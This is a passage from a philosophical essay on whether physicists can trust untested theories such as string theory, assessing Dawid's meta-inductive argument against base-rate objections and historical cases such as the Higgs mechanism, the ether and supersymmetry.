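Other decisions depend on the theories' absolute probabilities. A cosmologist who uses string theory as a premise in a model of the early universe takes a much greater risk if the theory's probability is 0.30 than if it is 0.60. A government choosing between fundamental physics and another field would expect twice as much from the ten physicists if both probabilities doubled. Physicists who tell the public what they have learned about gravity should say different things in the two cases.

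The largest difference is in how many people should search for theories that nobody has thought of. At 0.30 and 0.05, there is a 65% chance that neither known theory is viable, and several of the ten should probably search. At 0.60 and 0.10, that chance is only 30%, and fewer need to. Someone who recommends pursuit without belief still has to estimate how likely it is that all the known theories are wrong in order to decide how many people to assign to this search.

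## Whether past success carries over to a new theory

To estimate how likely it is that all the known theories are wrong, a physicist needs some idea of how often theories in the field succeed. Dawid estimates this from the theories that experimenters have already tested. Applying their success rate to a new theory is probably the most disputed step in his argument, though the philosophers who have studied it most closely were mainly arguing about whether successful theories are true.

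### The base-rate objection

The no-miracles argument infers that successful theories are probably true because false ones would rarely succeed. In 2000 the philosopher Colin Howson objected that this ignores how rare true theories may be. *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* (Dyck, 2023) illustrates the mistake with a medical test that gives the right result 95% of the time for both ill and healthy people. If one person in a thousand has the disease, fewer than 2% of those who test positive have it, because healthy people with a wrong result greatly outnumber ill people with a right one.

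Howson's objection compares a theory's truth to having a disease and its success to testing positive. Suppose that one theory in a thousand is approximately true, and that 95% of true theories and 5% of false ones succeed. Out of 100,000 theories, 100 are true and 95 of those succeed, while 99,900 are false and 4,995 of those succeed. The probability that a successful theory is true is therefore 95/5,090, or about 0.019. This is almost nineteen times the initial probability of 0.001, but the theory is still almost certainly false.

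The philosopher Stathis Psillos replied that the rarity of true theories is irrelevant, because only truth can explain a theory's success. Dyck answers that the same reasoning would mislead a doctor. A patient who tests positive for a rare disease is probably healthy, even though the disease would explain the result and good health would not.

Dawid's evidence is open to a similar objection. In the running example, physicists fail to find rivals for 60% of viable theories, but also for 31% of non-viable ones. A failed search therefore roughly doubles the odds that a theory is viable, whatever they were before. If only one theory in a thousand were viable, about two in a thousand of those without known rivals would be viable.

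### Taking the starting probability from the record

Dawid and Hartmann answered Howson in 2018 with a model that takes the starting probability from a field's record. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, sets out their model and defends it. Suppose that experimenters have tested a number of theories in a field, and that a share R of them succeeded. If a new theory counts as a random pick from the field, its chance of success is also about R. Let k be the rate at which false theories succeed. Then

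P(succeeds) = P(succeeds | true) × P(true) + k × P(false)

Neither P(succeeds | true) nor P(false) can exceed 1, so P(succeeds) is at most P(true) + k. It follows that

P(true) ≥ R − k

If R is 0.4 and k is 0.05, the new theory has at least a 0.35 probability of being true before anybody tests it. If it then passes its test, the probability rises to at least 0.875.

Nobody who accepts these figures can also hold that only one theory in a thousand is true, because then only about 5% of the field's theories would have succeeded, not 40%. A sceptic can still say that the record is too short. But a growing record gradually outweighs everyone's starting opinions, so the sceptic and the believer need only wait for more tests. (This is less help in a field where experimenters seldom get to test anything.)

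Dawid's meta-inductive argument depends only on the estimate of R, because it concerns whether a theory will pass its tests, and R is a direct estimate of that. Estimating the probability that the theory is true also requires k, which is much harder to know. If someone believed that false theories often succeed and put k at 0.3, the lower limit on that probability would fall from 0.35 to 0.10, but the theory's chance of passing its tests would still be 0.4.

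Dawid also needs a higher success rate than scientific realists do. Suppose that R is only 0.15 and k is 0.05. A theory that has passed its test then has a probability of at least 0.67 of being true, which is enough for a realist, but an untested theory has only a 15% chance of passing. Realists can accept a modest success rate because they also have the theory's own success as evidence, whereas anyone defending an untested theory has only the rate.

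### Incompatible theories that all succeed

*An argument against global no miracles arguments* (Boge 2018) challenges the model in two ways, one of which concerns truth. Suppose a field's theories fall into five equally large families, and theories from different families contradict each other. At most one family can contain true theories, so a theory picked at random is true with a probability of at most 0.2. But the model requires a probability of at least 0.35 if 40% of the field's theories succeed and k is 0.05.

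Boge gives nuclear physics as an example of such a field. Some successful models of the atomic nucleus assume that its particles interact strongly, while others assume that they hardly interact at all. Boge adds that a realist cannot keep only the parts of each model that produce the right predictions, because those are the parts that conflict.

Nyström accepts the arithmetic but concludes that k must be larger than the realist thought. If at most 20% of the theories are true and 40% succeed, then at least a quarter of the false ones must succeed. Nyström rightly says that this is awkward for realists but gives no reason to expect the successes to stop. Dawid has even less of a problem, since two contradictory models of the nucleus can both be viable, each for the experiments it describes well.

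### A new forecaster in ancient Greece

Boge also challenges the estimate of R. He imagines a group of weather forecasters in ancient Greece who have been somewhat successful, relying on past experience and their own ideas of how weather works. A new forecaster appears. Boge sees no reason to expect her to do as well as the others just because she also talks about the weather. That expectation would depend on whether she knew them, shared their beliefs or used their methods.

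Boge makes the same point about general relativity. It agreed with Newton's theory in most situations but made new predictions where the two differ, and he asks why the success of Newton's theory and special relativity should have made anyone expect those predictions to be right. There were also several rival theories of gravity before general relativity was empirically confirmed. If the field's success rate applied to each new theory, physicists should have expected the rivals to succeed too.

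Nyström replies by considering a person who knows only that a theory belongs to the field. This person has some opinion, however vague, about the field's overall success rate, and to be consistent they must give the next theory the chance of success that this opinion implies. Each success makes the higher rates more probable, as in the earlier example of favourable and unfavourable fields, and so raises the next theory's chance. Boge suggests that this kind of learning works only if the new theory's success would logically guarantee the earlier ones. Nyström correctly answers that evidence does not need such a guarantee. For example, a cough makes flu more probable even though some people with flu never cough.

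Nyström agrees that the past success rate may not apply if there is a known relevant difference between the new theory and the old ones. But he holds that the sceptic has to identify the difference and show that it counts against the new theory. Some differences count in its favour, since a new theory may do better than its predecessors because science has advanced.

Nyström is right as a matter of logic, since nobody who knows nothing about how the forecasters differ can consistently expect the new one to do worse. But physicists always know something about how theories differ, including what a theory is about, how its inventors arrived at it and how far it lies from anything experimenters have measured. Boge's questions about the forecaster are therefore sensible, and once they are answered, the success rate of the whole group no longer settles the matter. It also seems unfair to put the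 whole burden of proof on the sceptic. Someone who cites the record as a reason for trust is claiming that the new theory resembles the old ones, and should be able to defend that claim.

Nyström's answer about the rivals to general relativity is less satisfactory. He points out that a well-founded expectation can turn out wrong, and that physicists would have lowered their estimate of the success rate if one theory after another had failed. But if five theories predict different results for the same experiment, at most one can pass. Their chances of passing cannot add up to more than 1, so physicists can tell before the experiment that a success rate of 0.8 does not apply to each of them.

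Dawid's stricter version of the meta-inductive argument avoids this difficulty by counting only theories that had no known rivals. The competing theories of gravity would not have qualified, and neither would general relativity while physicists took those rivals seriously.

### What would make the new theory fail

Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, offers a way to tell which differences between an old theory and a new one matter. He sees nothing suspicious in judging a method by its record, since people do this whenever they check an instrument or decide whether to believe an acquaintance. A meteorologist once told him that forecasting the same weather as today still compared well with more sophisticated methods. She may have been joking, he says, but a track record is the right kind of evidence for such a claim.

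Lipton's main condition is that good evidence must "track" the conclusion. If the conclusion were false, the evidence would have been different, and nobody would have drawn the inference. A thermometer that has agreed with other instruments for years meets this condition, because a faulty one would probably have disagreed with them at some point. But the past readings must have been checked independently, not just accepted because someone trusted the thermometer. The record of tested theories meets this requirement because experimenters did the checking. It would no longer do so if physicists began to count theories as successes because experts trusted them.

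The meta-inductive argument uses the record of past theories as evidence about how physicists choose which theories to trust, and only through that as evidence about string theory. At first sight, it fails the tracking condition badly, because the standard model would have passed its tests whether or not string theory is viable. Lipton describes a similar puzzle about a person who has often lied. The past lies would still have been lies even if the person were telling the truth today, but they are evidence about today's statement because they show what the person is like.

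How well past success supports a new theory depends on whether the things that could make physicists wrong about that theory would also have made them wrong before. Lipton gives the example of ravens. If Arctic ravens were white, the cause would be their local environment, and British ravens would still be black. Seeing black ravens in Britain, however many, is therefore poor evidence about the colour of ravens in the Arctic.

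If physicists were careless about looking for rival theories, many of their earlier judgements would have been wrong too, so a good record is evidence against such carelessness. But experiments corrected physicists throughout the period the record covers, so we cannot tell from it whether they still judge well without that correction. Nyström's request for a specific difference is fair, but this makes it easy to meet when a theory lies far beyond the reach of experiments.

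### Which theories to count

Even without such a difference, someone has to choose which past theories to compare with the new one. Statisticians call the chosen group the reference class. An insurer faces the same choice with a new driver who is young, lives in the country and owns an old car, since young drivers, rural drivers and owners of old cars each have their own accident rate.

In the running example, experimenters had tested five similar theories and four had passed, so the new theory started with a probability of 0.80. The table shows how that probability changes when a historian widens the group by adding theories that all failed. The last column applies if the group includes every theory proposed in the field, in which case a failed search for rivals is additional evidence.

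| Record of the group | Starting probability of the new theory | 95% range for the true success rate | Probability after a failed search for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.36 to 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 4 of 20 | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.42 | 0.34 |

The theory and the search for rivals are the same in every row. Changing only which other theories the theory is grouped with lowers the final figure from 0.86 to 0.34.

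The third column shows how little a handful of cases can establish. It assumes that a physicist initially considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After four successes in five, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about a third to nearly 1. A record of 40 out of 50 would narrow the range to 0.67 to 0.89, but no research programme in fundamental physics has fifty theories that are both similar and independent.

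Nyström points out that a realist doesn't need an exact rate, since it may be enough to know that R lies within some range. This helps the realist, who can manage with 0.15, more than it helps Dawid, because a range from 0.36 to 0.96 is compatible with both a theory that will probably fail and one that is almost sure to succeed.

Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, argue that nobody can count, or even fairly sample, all the theories that scientists considered on the way to the present ones. Counting only accepted theories is easy, but scientists accepted them largely because they had succeeded, so a high success rate among them is unsurprising. Magnus and Callender also doubt that there is a neutral way to decide where one theory ends and another begins, for example when counting theories of Newtonian mechanics.

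Dyck suggests that the right group would contain every theory that scientists selected for testing, including those that failed. This raises k as well as R, because scientists have already thrown out the obviously hopeless ideas, and the false theories that remain are better than average.

Dawid's rule of counting theories that physicists trusted for lack of rivals answers these worries well, because it counts those theories whether or not they succeeded. It also requires judging only whether each theory passed its tests, not whether it was true, which avoids a dispute that Dyck describes over the nineteenth-century wave theory of light. Cornelis Menke cited the theory's successful predictions in support of the no-miracles argument, while Larry Laudan listed it among the false theories because it relied on the ether, a substance that was supposed to fill space and carry the waves. The two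 can disagree about the ether and still agree on which experimental results the theory predicted correctly.

The rule cannot make up for gaps in the historical record, which Dyck says are certainly not random. Textbooks cover the theories that worked, so even a historian who applies the rule evenly could miss most of the failures.

### What earned the success

The theories in a well-chosen group may still have succeeded because of some feature that the new theory lacks. Suppose a record contains five theories, none of which had known rivals. The four that succeeded began as attempts to explain a puzzling measurement, and the one that failed did not. A new theory without known rivals then seems to have a four-in-five chance of success. But if the successes depended on those measurements, and the new theory didn't begin with one, the only comparable theory in the record is the one that failed.

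Physicists have faced this problem with naturalness, the expectation that a theory's constants need no delicate adjustment to match experimental results. Naturalness has a record of successes, which a defender could use in a meta-inductive argument. In *What Naturalness Measures*, Stefano Profumo says a defence in Dawid's style would most naturally take this form, but argues that the record supports only a narrower principle.

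Gerard 't Hooft formulated the narrower principle, now known as technical naturalness. A small constant is natural in this sense if the theory would become more symmetrical were the constant exactly zero. The electron's mass is the standard example. Setting it to zero would add a symmetry, so quantum corrections to the mass are proportional to the mass itself. A small mass therefore stays small without fine-tuning.

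The broader principle uses a measure of how sensitive a theory's results are to its inputs, which Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice proposed in 1988. If changing an input by 1% changes the result by 10%, the sensitivity is 10. *The life cycle of scientific principles* (2025) gives 10 as their original limit for an acceptable theory and reports that physicists have since raised the limit repeatedly. One of them, Wells, allowed sensitivities of up to a million in 2023.

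Profumo's examples of success are an early limit on the mass of the charm quark and an estimate of the energy at which new particles should appear, based on the slight difference in mass between charged and neutral pions. He says both were arguments from symmetry and from sensitivity to high energies, with a definite structural basis. Neither depended on treating a large sensitivity as a sign that a theory was improbable. The record therefore supports this kind of reasoning, which was already well grounded, but not the claim that finely tuned theories are unlikely to be right.

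Profumo is right that a success counts only for the reasoning that produced it, but the line he draws between kinds of reasoning is less sharp than it looks. Physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find new particles partly because they estimated how large the quantum corrections to the Higgs mass would be without them, and the charm and pion arguments used similar estimates. Someone who credits the successes to one principle and blames another for the collider's failure to find such particles is separating the two principles after seeing the results. It may be fairer to say that a single principle had two successes and one failure.

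According to *The life cycle of scientific principles*, physicists also applied the naturalness principle to the charm quark retrospectively. If successes can be added afterwards and the principle's limit rises whenever a theory exceeds it, the principle can hardly acquire a bad record. By Lipton's standard, its good record is therefore weak evidence, because it would have looked much the same if the principle were unreliable.

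Naturalness might be justified without appeal to its past success. *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems* (2025) claims that naturalness is useful only if one assumes that chance played a part in setting the constants. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, argues that this assumption is unnecessary because the probabilities are degrees of belief. Suppose one theory allows a quantity to have any whole value from 1 to 100, another allows only 1 to 10, and the allowed values are equally likely on each theory. If experimenters measure 7, the result was ten times as probable on the second theory, so it supports that theory over the first. The first theory could match the result only through a lucky choice among its many possible values.

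This reasoning is valid, but it depends on the probabilities a physicist assigns to the values beforehand. If the first theory had made small values more likely than large ones, the second theory's advantage would be smaller. Profumo objects that nobody can observe the many universes needed to determine which probabilities are correct. Whoever is right, the argument about probabilities has to be justified without relying on the charm quark.

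### The opposite lesson from the same history

Laudan drew a much gloomier conclusion from the history of science. In 1981 he claimed that for every successful past theory whose basic entities scientists still believe in, one could find "half a dozen" successful ones whose entities they have since given up, such as phlogiston, the substance that burning materials were supposed to release. Philosophers have turned his claim into the pessimistic induction, the argument that today's successful theories are probably false because most successful past theories were false. Magnus and Callender calculate that if six successful theories are false for every true one, a successful theory has a one-in-seven chance of being true.

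The pessimistic induction ignores how common true theories are, the same fault that Howson found in the no-miracles argument. Suppose, as in his example, that 95% of true theories succeed and 5% of false ones do. If only about one past theory in 115 was true, six out of seven successful ones would have been false, as Laudan said. But if one theory in three is true today, more than 90% of today's successful theories are true. We therefore can't infer anything about present theories from Laudan's ratio unless we also know how common true theories were then and are now. Magnus and Callender think the debate never ends because each side's argument depends on a number that neither side has. They recommend arguing instead about particular cases, such as whether atoms exist, using the evidence that scientists use.

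Lipton rejects the pessimistic induction for other reasons. Successive theories in a field contradict one another, so if today's theory is true, its predecessors must have been false. We would therefore expect the earlier theories to be false whether or not current science is right. He adds that scientists now have more data, better instruments and knowledge of the faults in earlier theories, so extrapolating from the past is unsafe.

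This last point should also trouble optimists, because if present science differs too much from past science for old failures to count against it, old successes may not count in its favour either. The advantages Lipton lists also suit theories that experimenters have tested. A theory far beyond the reach of experiments benefits from knowledge of its predecessors' faults, but better instruments help it little, and it has less data of its own than its predecessors had when physicists accepted them.

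Laudan's history is less damaging to Dawid than to the realist, because the theories Laudan lists were successful. A person can believe that most theories are fundamentally false and still expect the next one to predict well. Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, defends an optimistic induction that is compatible with the pessimistic one. He argues that later theories in physics have preserved the observable distinctions that earlier ones drew. If an old theory implied that two regions of space and time differ observably, its successor implies that they do too. For example, scientists kept the patterns of light and dark that the wave theory described even after they abandoned the ether.

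Gyenis's induction gives good reason to think that physicists will not lose what their tested theories have achieved. It doesn't support an untested theory, which has no such achievements to preserve.

Dawid also cannot ignore how many theories scientists have replaced. Each replacement revealed a rival that nobody had thought of, along with some experiments where the old theory went wrong. How much this matters depends on whether a historian counts theories or rounds of tests. If five theories each passed nine rounds and failed the tenth, the record is five failures in five theories, but 45 successes in 50 rounds.

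Counting by round suits Dawid's notion of viability, which concerns a given range of experiments. It would justify 90% confidence that a theory that had already passed several tests would pass the next one. But most of the 45 successes came from theories that had recently passed other tests, and each new test went only a little further than the last. An untested theory resembles the five before their first round, so the relevant figure is how many passed that round. The example assumes that all five did. In real physics, a historian would have to find out what physicists believed before each first test, including the tests that theories failed.

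## What the history of physics shows

Dawid's strongest case is the Higgs mechanism. In 1964 several groups of physicists independently proposed that a field fills all of space and gives particles mass by interacting with them. Over the next 48 years, most particle physicists became convinced that the mechanism was right, and governments spent billions of dollars on the Large Hadron Collider, which was built largely to find the particle associated with this field. Experimenters there discovered it in 2012.

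### The Higgs mechanism

In *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, the philosopher William Wolf sets out Dawid's account of why physicists were so sure. It has four steps:

1. To describe fast particles at atomic and smaller scales, physicists need quantum field theory, which combines quantum mechanics with special relativity.
2. Calculations in such a theory give infinite answers unless the theory is renormalizable, meaning that physicists can absorb the infinities into a few measured quantities.
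3. To be renormalizable, a theory of the forces needs gauge symmetry. Its predictions must stay the same when one changes the fields in a certain way, by a different amount at each point in space and time.
4. Some of the particles that carry forces have mass, and writing their masses straight into the equations destroys the symmetry. The only known way to keep both is spontaneous symmetry breaking, in which the equations have the symmetry but the state of lowest energy does not.

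The Higgs field breaks the electroweak symmetry because it is nonzero even in empty space. The W and Z particles interact with it and so have mass, while the photon does not and stays massless.

Experiments had strongly supported the theories that physicists built in the first three steps, and had shown that these particles are heavy. Only the claim that nothing else could reconcile the masses with the symmetry depended on a failed search for alternatives.

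Physicists were confident only about the general Higgs mechanism. Dawid notes that they left open whether the particle was elementary or composite, and whether it was the standard kind or a supersymmetric one. Some of these questions are still open. A general claim is easier to get right than a detailed model, so the Higgs success is evidence only about equally general claims.

Dawid calls the trust nearly unanimous, which is fair, though some theorists built models without a Higgs particle and Stephen Hawking lost a $100 bet that nobody would find it. Nowry (2024) points out in *The Shortcomings of Extra-Empirical Justifications for String Theory* that Dawid's account of the Higgs mechanism uses the lack of alternatives and the track record of particle physics, but no unexpected explanations. String theory, by Dawid's own account, needs all three. The 2012 discovery therefore did not test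 the combination of arguments on which trust in string theory depends.

### An expanding universe and gravitational waves

Wolf adds two cases in which physicists had tested general relativity in the solar system and applied it far beyond. The cosmologist Jim Peebles has argued that this kind of trust in a theory played a large part in his field. Wolf estimates that cosmologists extended general relativity over more than fifteen powers of ten in distance.

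Einstein applied general relativity to the whole universe in 1917. Like most astronomers then, he assumed that the universe is static, and he added a term to his equations, the cosmological constant, to keep it static. Alexander Friedmann in 1922 and Georges Lemaître in 1927 found solutions in which the universe expands. In 1930 Arthur Eddington showed that Einstein's static universe is unstable, since the slightest disturbance would make it expand or collapse. Anyone who trusted general relativity therefore had to expect a changing universe. Einstein wrote in 1931 that the instability was reason enough to abandon his static model, apart from the observations.

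But in 1929, two years before Einstein's remark, Edwin Hubble had already published his evidence that distant galaxies are moving away from us. Wolf cites the historian Cormac O'Raifeartaigh's view that cosmologists had overlooked Lemaître's work because they lacked solid astronomical data. If so, theory alone persuaded hardly anybody between 1922 and 1929. Eddington's proof mattered because astronomers could not tell whether the galaxies' motions were a local peculiarity or a real expansion, and it gave them a reason to prefer expansion. The case shows theory helping physicists to interpret ambiguous data, but it is a poor example of physicists trusting a theory before they had data.

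In the same episode, physicists also wrongly accepted a static universe because they had no reason to doubt it, and Einstein changed his equations to fit that belief.

Gravitational waves are a better case. For decades physicists could not agree whether general relativity predicted them. Einstein at first doubted that they could exist, then derived three types. Eddington showed that two of these were artefacts of the choice of coordinates and cast doubt on the third. Einstein and Nathan Rosen later wrote a paper arguing that the waves did not exist, but Einstein abandoned that position after others found the mistake. Felix Pirani and Richard Feynman produced more convincing arguments that the waves were real, and a 1957 conference at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, started serious interest in detecting them.

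By 1972 William Press and Kip Thorne could write that general relativity predicted gravitational waves "unequivocally". The first two decades of searches found nothing, but physicists kept building detectors. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pair of neutron stars orbiting each other, and by 1979 observations showed the orbit shrinking as it should if the pair were losing energy to gravitational waves. In 2016 physicists announced the first direct detection of the waves.

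Here physicists' trust did come before the evidence, and it lasted through years of failed searches. But they were trusting a theory that had already passed tests, and the long dispute was over what that theory implied. They were right to rely on general relativity once they had done the mathematics properly, but the case offers little evidence about theories that have passed no tests of their own.

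### Atoms before Perrin

Atomism is Dawid's own historical parallel for string theory. *The Role of Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment in the Acceptance of Atomism* (Dawid 2020) examines how scientists came to accept atoms. Most nineteenth-century physicists thought nobody could "discover" an object too small to observe, but by the early twentieth century they thought this was possible. Dawid connects this change with physicists implicitly beginning to count judgements about possible alternative theories as part of confirmation.

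Atoms had a good deal of indirect support by the end of the nineteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century*, atomism contributed little to experimental science in the eighteenth century, but by the end of the next nobody disputed that the properties of chemical compounds depend on an atomic structure. The kinetic theory, which explains the behaviour of gases by the motion of their molecules, had impressive successes from 1860 to about 1885. Atoms then turned out to help explain electrochemistry and the light that substances emit, which looks very like the pattern described in Dawid's argument from unexpected explanations.

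Yet the leading scientists Wilhelm Ostwald, Pierre Duhem and Ernst Mach rejected atoms into the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They had an alternative in thermodynamics, which describes heat and many chemical processes without assuming any hidden structure. Brown (2015), in *Chemical atomism*, concludes that scientists did not accept atoms as real on the grounds that they were indispensable to the best chemical theory, but did not insist on seeing them either.

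The decisive evidence came from Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. In 1905 Einstein calculated how far the grains should drift if molecules were constantly striking them. According to *Viscosity from Newton to Modern Non-equilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, he began by contrasting the predictions of thermodynamics and the kinetic theory, so that an experiment could test which was right. Jean Perrin's measurements of 1908 agreed with Einstein and gave 6.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance (the modern value is 6.02 × 10<sup>23</sup>). Perrin ended his 1913 book by declaring that the atomic theory had won, but *On Einstein's Doctoral Thesis* quotes him as calling the sceptics' misgivings "both legitimate and undeniably useful". Einstein was less generous and attributed their resistance to philosophical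 prejudice.

Philosophers still argue about what Perrin achieved, and van Fraassen (2009) thinks the usual story that Perrin proved atoms exist distorts the episode. But viability requires only that a theory predict correctly, and Perrin's experiments settled which theory did so for Brownian motion.

Whether atomism counts as a success for Dawid depends on which claims we think physicists trusted. *What to Do If You Want to Defend a Theory* describes an 1875 paper in which James Clerk Maxwell defended molecules without any experimental proof of his fundamental claims. He was right that molecules exist but wrong that they obey classical mechanics. Maxwell already knew that his theory gave at most 1.33 for the ratio of two heat capacities of air, while the measured value was about 1.4. Physicists could explain the difference only after quantum mechanics arrived.

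Atomism counts as a success if a historian records only the claim that matter consists of molecules, but as a failure if the historian records Maxwell's whole theory. Either way, it is weak evidence that physicists can rely on a lack of alternatives, because those who doubted atomism had an alternative.

### The ether

Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light waves travel through the ether because every other wave they knew of travelled through a medium. Nowry, in a master's thesis, argues that Dawid's reasoning would have supported theories of the ether at least as well as it supports string theory.

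The Earth moves round the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so astronomers have to tilt their telescopes slightly to catch starlight, by up to 20.5 arcseconds. Light travels more slowly in glass than in air, and physicists expected a telescope containing glass to need a larger tilt of about 31 arcseconds. In 1810 François Arago found no difference. Augustin-Jean Fresnel explained this in 1818 by supposing that a transparent body drags some of the ether along with it. If N is the body's refractive index, the factor by which it slows light, then the body passes on to the light a fraction

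k = 1 − 1/N²

of its own speed. For water, N is 1.33 and k is about 0.43. Fresnel chose this formula to fit Arago's result, so the fit was no evidence for it. But in 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau tested it in a new way, by sending light through flowing water. The formula predicted a shift of 0.20 in the pattern of light and dark bands, measured in widths of a band, and Fizeau observed 0.23.

George Stokes had proposed in 1845 that the Earth drags the ether along completely, but his theory conflicted with both the tilt of telescopes and Fizeau's result. By the 1870s a physicist could reasonably have said that Fresnel's theory had no serious rival. Its known fault was that each colour seemed to need its own ether, because the refractive index is different for each colour.

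In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared light travelling along the direction of the Earth's motion with light travelling across it. If the ether streams past the Earth at speed v, light going a distance l and back along the stream should take longer than light going the same distance across it, by about

l v² / c³

where c is the speed of light. Their light paths were about eleven metres long, so the delay should have been around 4 × 10<sup>−16</sup> seconds, a fifth of the time one light wave takes to pass. Turning the instrument through a right angle should have moved the pattern by 0.4 of a band. They could detect a hundredth of a band, and they saw no such shift.

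Fresnel's theory is a historical example of the kind of failure Dawid's critics need. It had passed a new test and had no good rival, but it failed the next, more precise experiment. Nowry imagines aliens stripping the Earth of its metal shortly before that experiment, so that physicists could never do it. Those physicists would have had strong non-empirical reasons to trust Fresnel's theory.

Nowry's main example, a later theory, works less well. Hendrik Lorentz saved the ether by proposing that objects shrink slightly in their direction of motion through it. The shrinkage was about 55 billionths of a metre over the eleven-metre path. Physicists could not test the proposal directly, and Henri Poincaré at first complained that it was contrived. Lorentz then developed a wider set of equations, from which Fresnel's formula followed without any special assumption. In 1905 Poincaré showed that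 two of Lorentz's transformations in a row always amount to a single one, which made the theory much simpler. He kept the ether, although his theory implied that nobody could detect motion through it. Einstein dropped the ether in his theory of special relativity, which he published the same year.

Poincaré's theory made the same predictions as Einstein's for every experiment then possible, although Nowry treats it as refuted. Physicists gave up the ether because it no longer served any purpose. Dawid's standard of viability concerns only a theory's predictions, so Poincaré's theory met it.

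Dawid's book replies to the ether example differently, attributing the success of ether theories to the wave equation they contained. It suggests that the parts of string theory depend on one another too closely for anyone to keep one and discard the rest in the same way. Nowry answers that the ether also looked impossible to remove before Einstein. This is a good objection to inferring that strings exist, but it is less of a problem for someone who expects only that string theory's predictions will be correct.

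### Sakurai's theory of the strong force

In 1960 Jun John Sakurai proposed a theory of the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. He modelled it on the theory of electricity and magnetism, in which the photon interacts equally strongly with every particle of the same charge. In his theory five heavy particles carried the strong force, and their interactions followed the same rule. He could not calculate precise predictions, because every calculation beyond the roughest approximation gave infinite results.

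Sakurai could predict whether certain quantities were positive or negative. Ruiz de Olano, in *Confirmation, or Pursuit-Worthiness?*, gives an example. Nobody knew why pions and nucleons (protons and neutrons) attract each other when a quantity called their total isospin is 1/2 and repel each other when it is 3/2. In Sakurai's theory, the force was proportional to a number that equals −1 in the attracting case and +1/2 in the repelling one. He went on to explain several other seemingly unrelated puzzles, and remarked that the chance of a theory getting ten yes-or-no predictions right by luck is one in 1,024.

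That figure is based on a wrong theory having an even chance of getting each prediction right. Some wrong theories do much better, because they share whatever feature of Sakurai's theory produced the right signs. A theory with an 80% chance on each prediction would get all ten right about one time in nine. Dawid concedes that unexpected explanations in general have this weakness, and Sakurai's theory is a historical example.

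Sakurai's theory also contradicted itself. Gauge symmetry, his reason for proposing it, required the five particles to have no mass, but his explanations required them to be heavy. He called this perhaps the most serious objection to the theory and published anyway, hoping somebody would have a clever idea. Four years later the Higgs mechanism solved the same problem for a different force.

Experimenters found heavy particles of roughly the kind Sakurai described, beginning with the rho and omega mesons in 1961. But these consist of quarks and do not carry the fundamental strong force, which physicists now describe with quantum chromodynamics, another gauge theory based on a different symmetry. Sakurai also showed that several gauge forces can coexist in one theory without changing one another's strengths, a result the standard model still relies on.

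Ruiz de Olano uses the case to question Dawid's history. On Dawid's account, the success of the standard model shows that physicists can rely on the absence of known rivals and on unexpected explanations. Sakurai did cite unexpected explanations, but only to show that his theory was "at least worth trying". He knew it could not be viable as it stood. If other physicists meant the same, the success of the standard model is evidence of what they thought worth pursuing, not of what they believed.

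One physicist's motives cannot establish that. One can also apply Sakurai's argument to gauge theories of the strong force in general, in which case he was right. Ruiz de Olano considers this reply, which he credits to the philosopher Casey McCoy, and answers that nobody could have said in 1960 which family of theories to include. Sakurai himself was willing to add the masses by hand, which would have taken his theory out of the gauge family.

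### Supersymmetry at the Large Hadron Collider

Supersymmetry looked like a strong candidate by Dawid's criteria. Theorists developed it as an extension of symmetries that had worked well in particle physics. It then turned out to protect the Higgs particle's mass from large quantum corrections, to make the strengths of three forces meet at high energy, and to supply a stable particle that could be dark matter. Protecting the Higgs mass required the particles it predicted to be not much heavier than the Higgs particle (0.125 TeV), so many theorists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find them.

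The Large Hadron Collider has not found the particles that supersymmetry predicts. Searches in the data from 2015 to 2018 rule out gluinos, the partners of the particles that carry the strong force, with masses up to about 2.3 TeV, and partners of the top quark up to about 1.3 TeV. These limits assume that the lightest new particle is fairly light, and they weaken considerably if the new particles have similar masses. Partners that do not feel the strong force could be much lighter and still have escaped detection.

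Nowry concludes that experiments have effectively ruled out low-energy supersymmetry. This goes a little too far, given the gaps in the searches, but the version that most physicists expected is in serious trouble. String theory survives because it needs supersymmetry only at some energy, which may be far too high for any collider to reach. Theorists can therefore raise the predicted masses after every failed search, which Nowry compares to the way physicists kept adjusting the ether.

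Nowry reports that Dawid, in his book, expected a discovery of low-energy supersymmetry to strengthen the case for non-empirical arguments, so its absence has to count as a failure in their record. Dawid could say that supersymmetry never belonged in the record because physicists knew of other ways to protect the Higgs mass, including technicolor, which replaces the elementary Higgs particle with a new strong force, and theories with extra dimensions of space. But then its discovery would not have counted as a success either.

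With so few cases, one failure makes a large difference. Suppose a physicist starts by thinking every success rate equally likely and counts the standard model and the Higgs mechanism as two successes out of two. The next theory then has a 75% chance of success. Counting supersymmetry as a failure lowers it to 60%.

### What the successes have in common

Wolf finds that the convincing successes follow two patterns. In some, a tested theory contradicts the data unless physicists add the untested part. For example, the standard model without the Higgs mechanism predicts massless W and Z particles, but these particles have mass. In others, the untested claim follows from the tested theory with nothing added, as gravitational waves follow from general relativity. Wolf thinks the track record gives strong support only where one of these connections exists, and he doubts that cosmic inflation has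 one.

This may no longer be an induction over many theories. Wolf says in a footnote that Dawid meant the meta-inductive argument to draw support from *other* confirmed theories. Wolf still includes the general relativity cases because extending one theory over fifteen orders of magnitude carries a risk similar to moving from one theory to the next.

The evidence is different, though the risk may be similar. Physicists expected gravitational waves because general relativity had passed its tests. They would have had almost as much reason to expect the waves if half the other theories in physics had failed. Most of the argument for the Higgs also rested on tests of the theory itself. Before 2012, experimenters had already checked many predictions that were correct only if the calculation included the Higgs field. This is the ordinary testing that Chall says makes the meta-inductive argument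 redundant.

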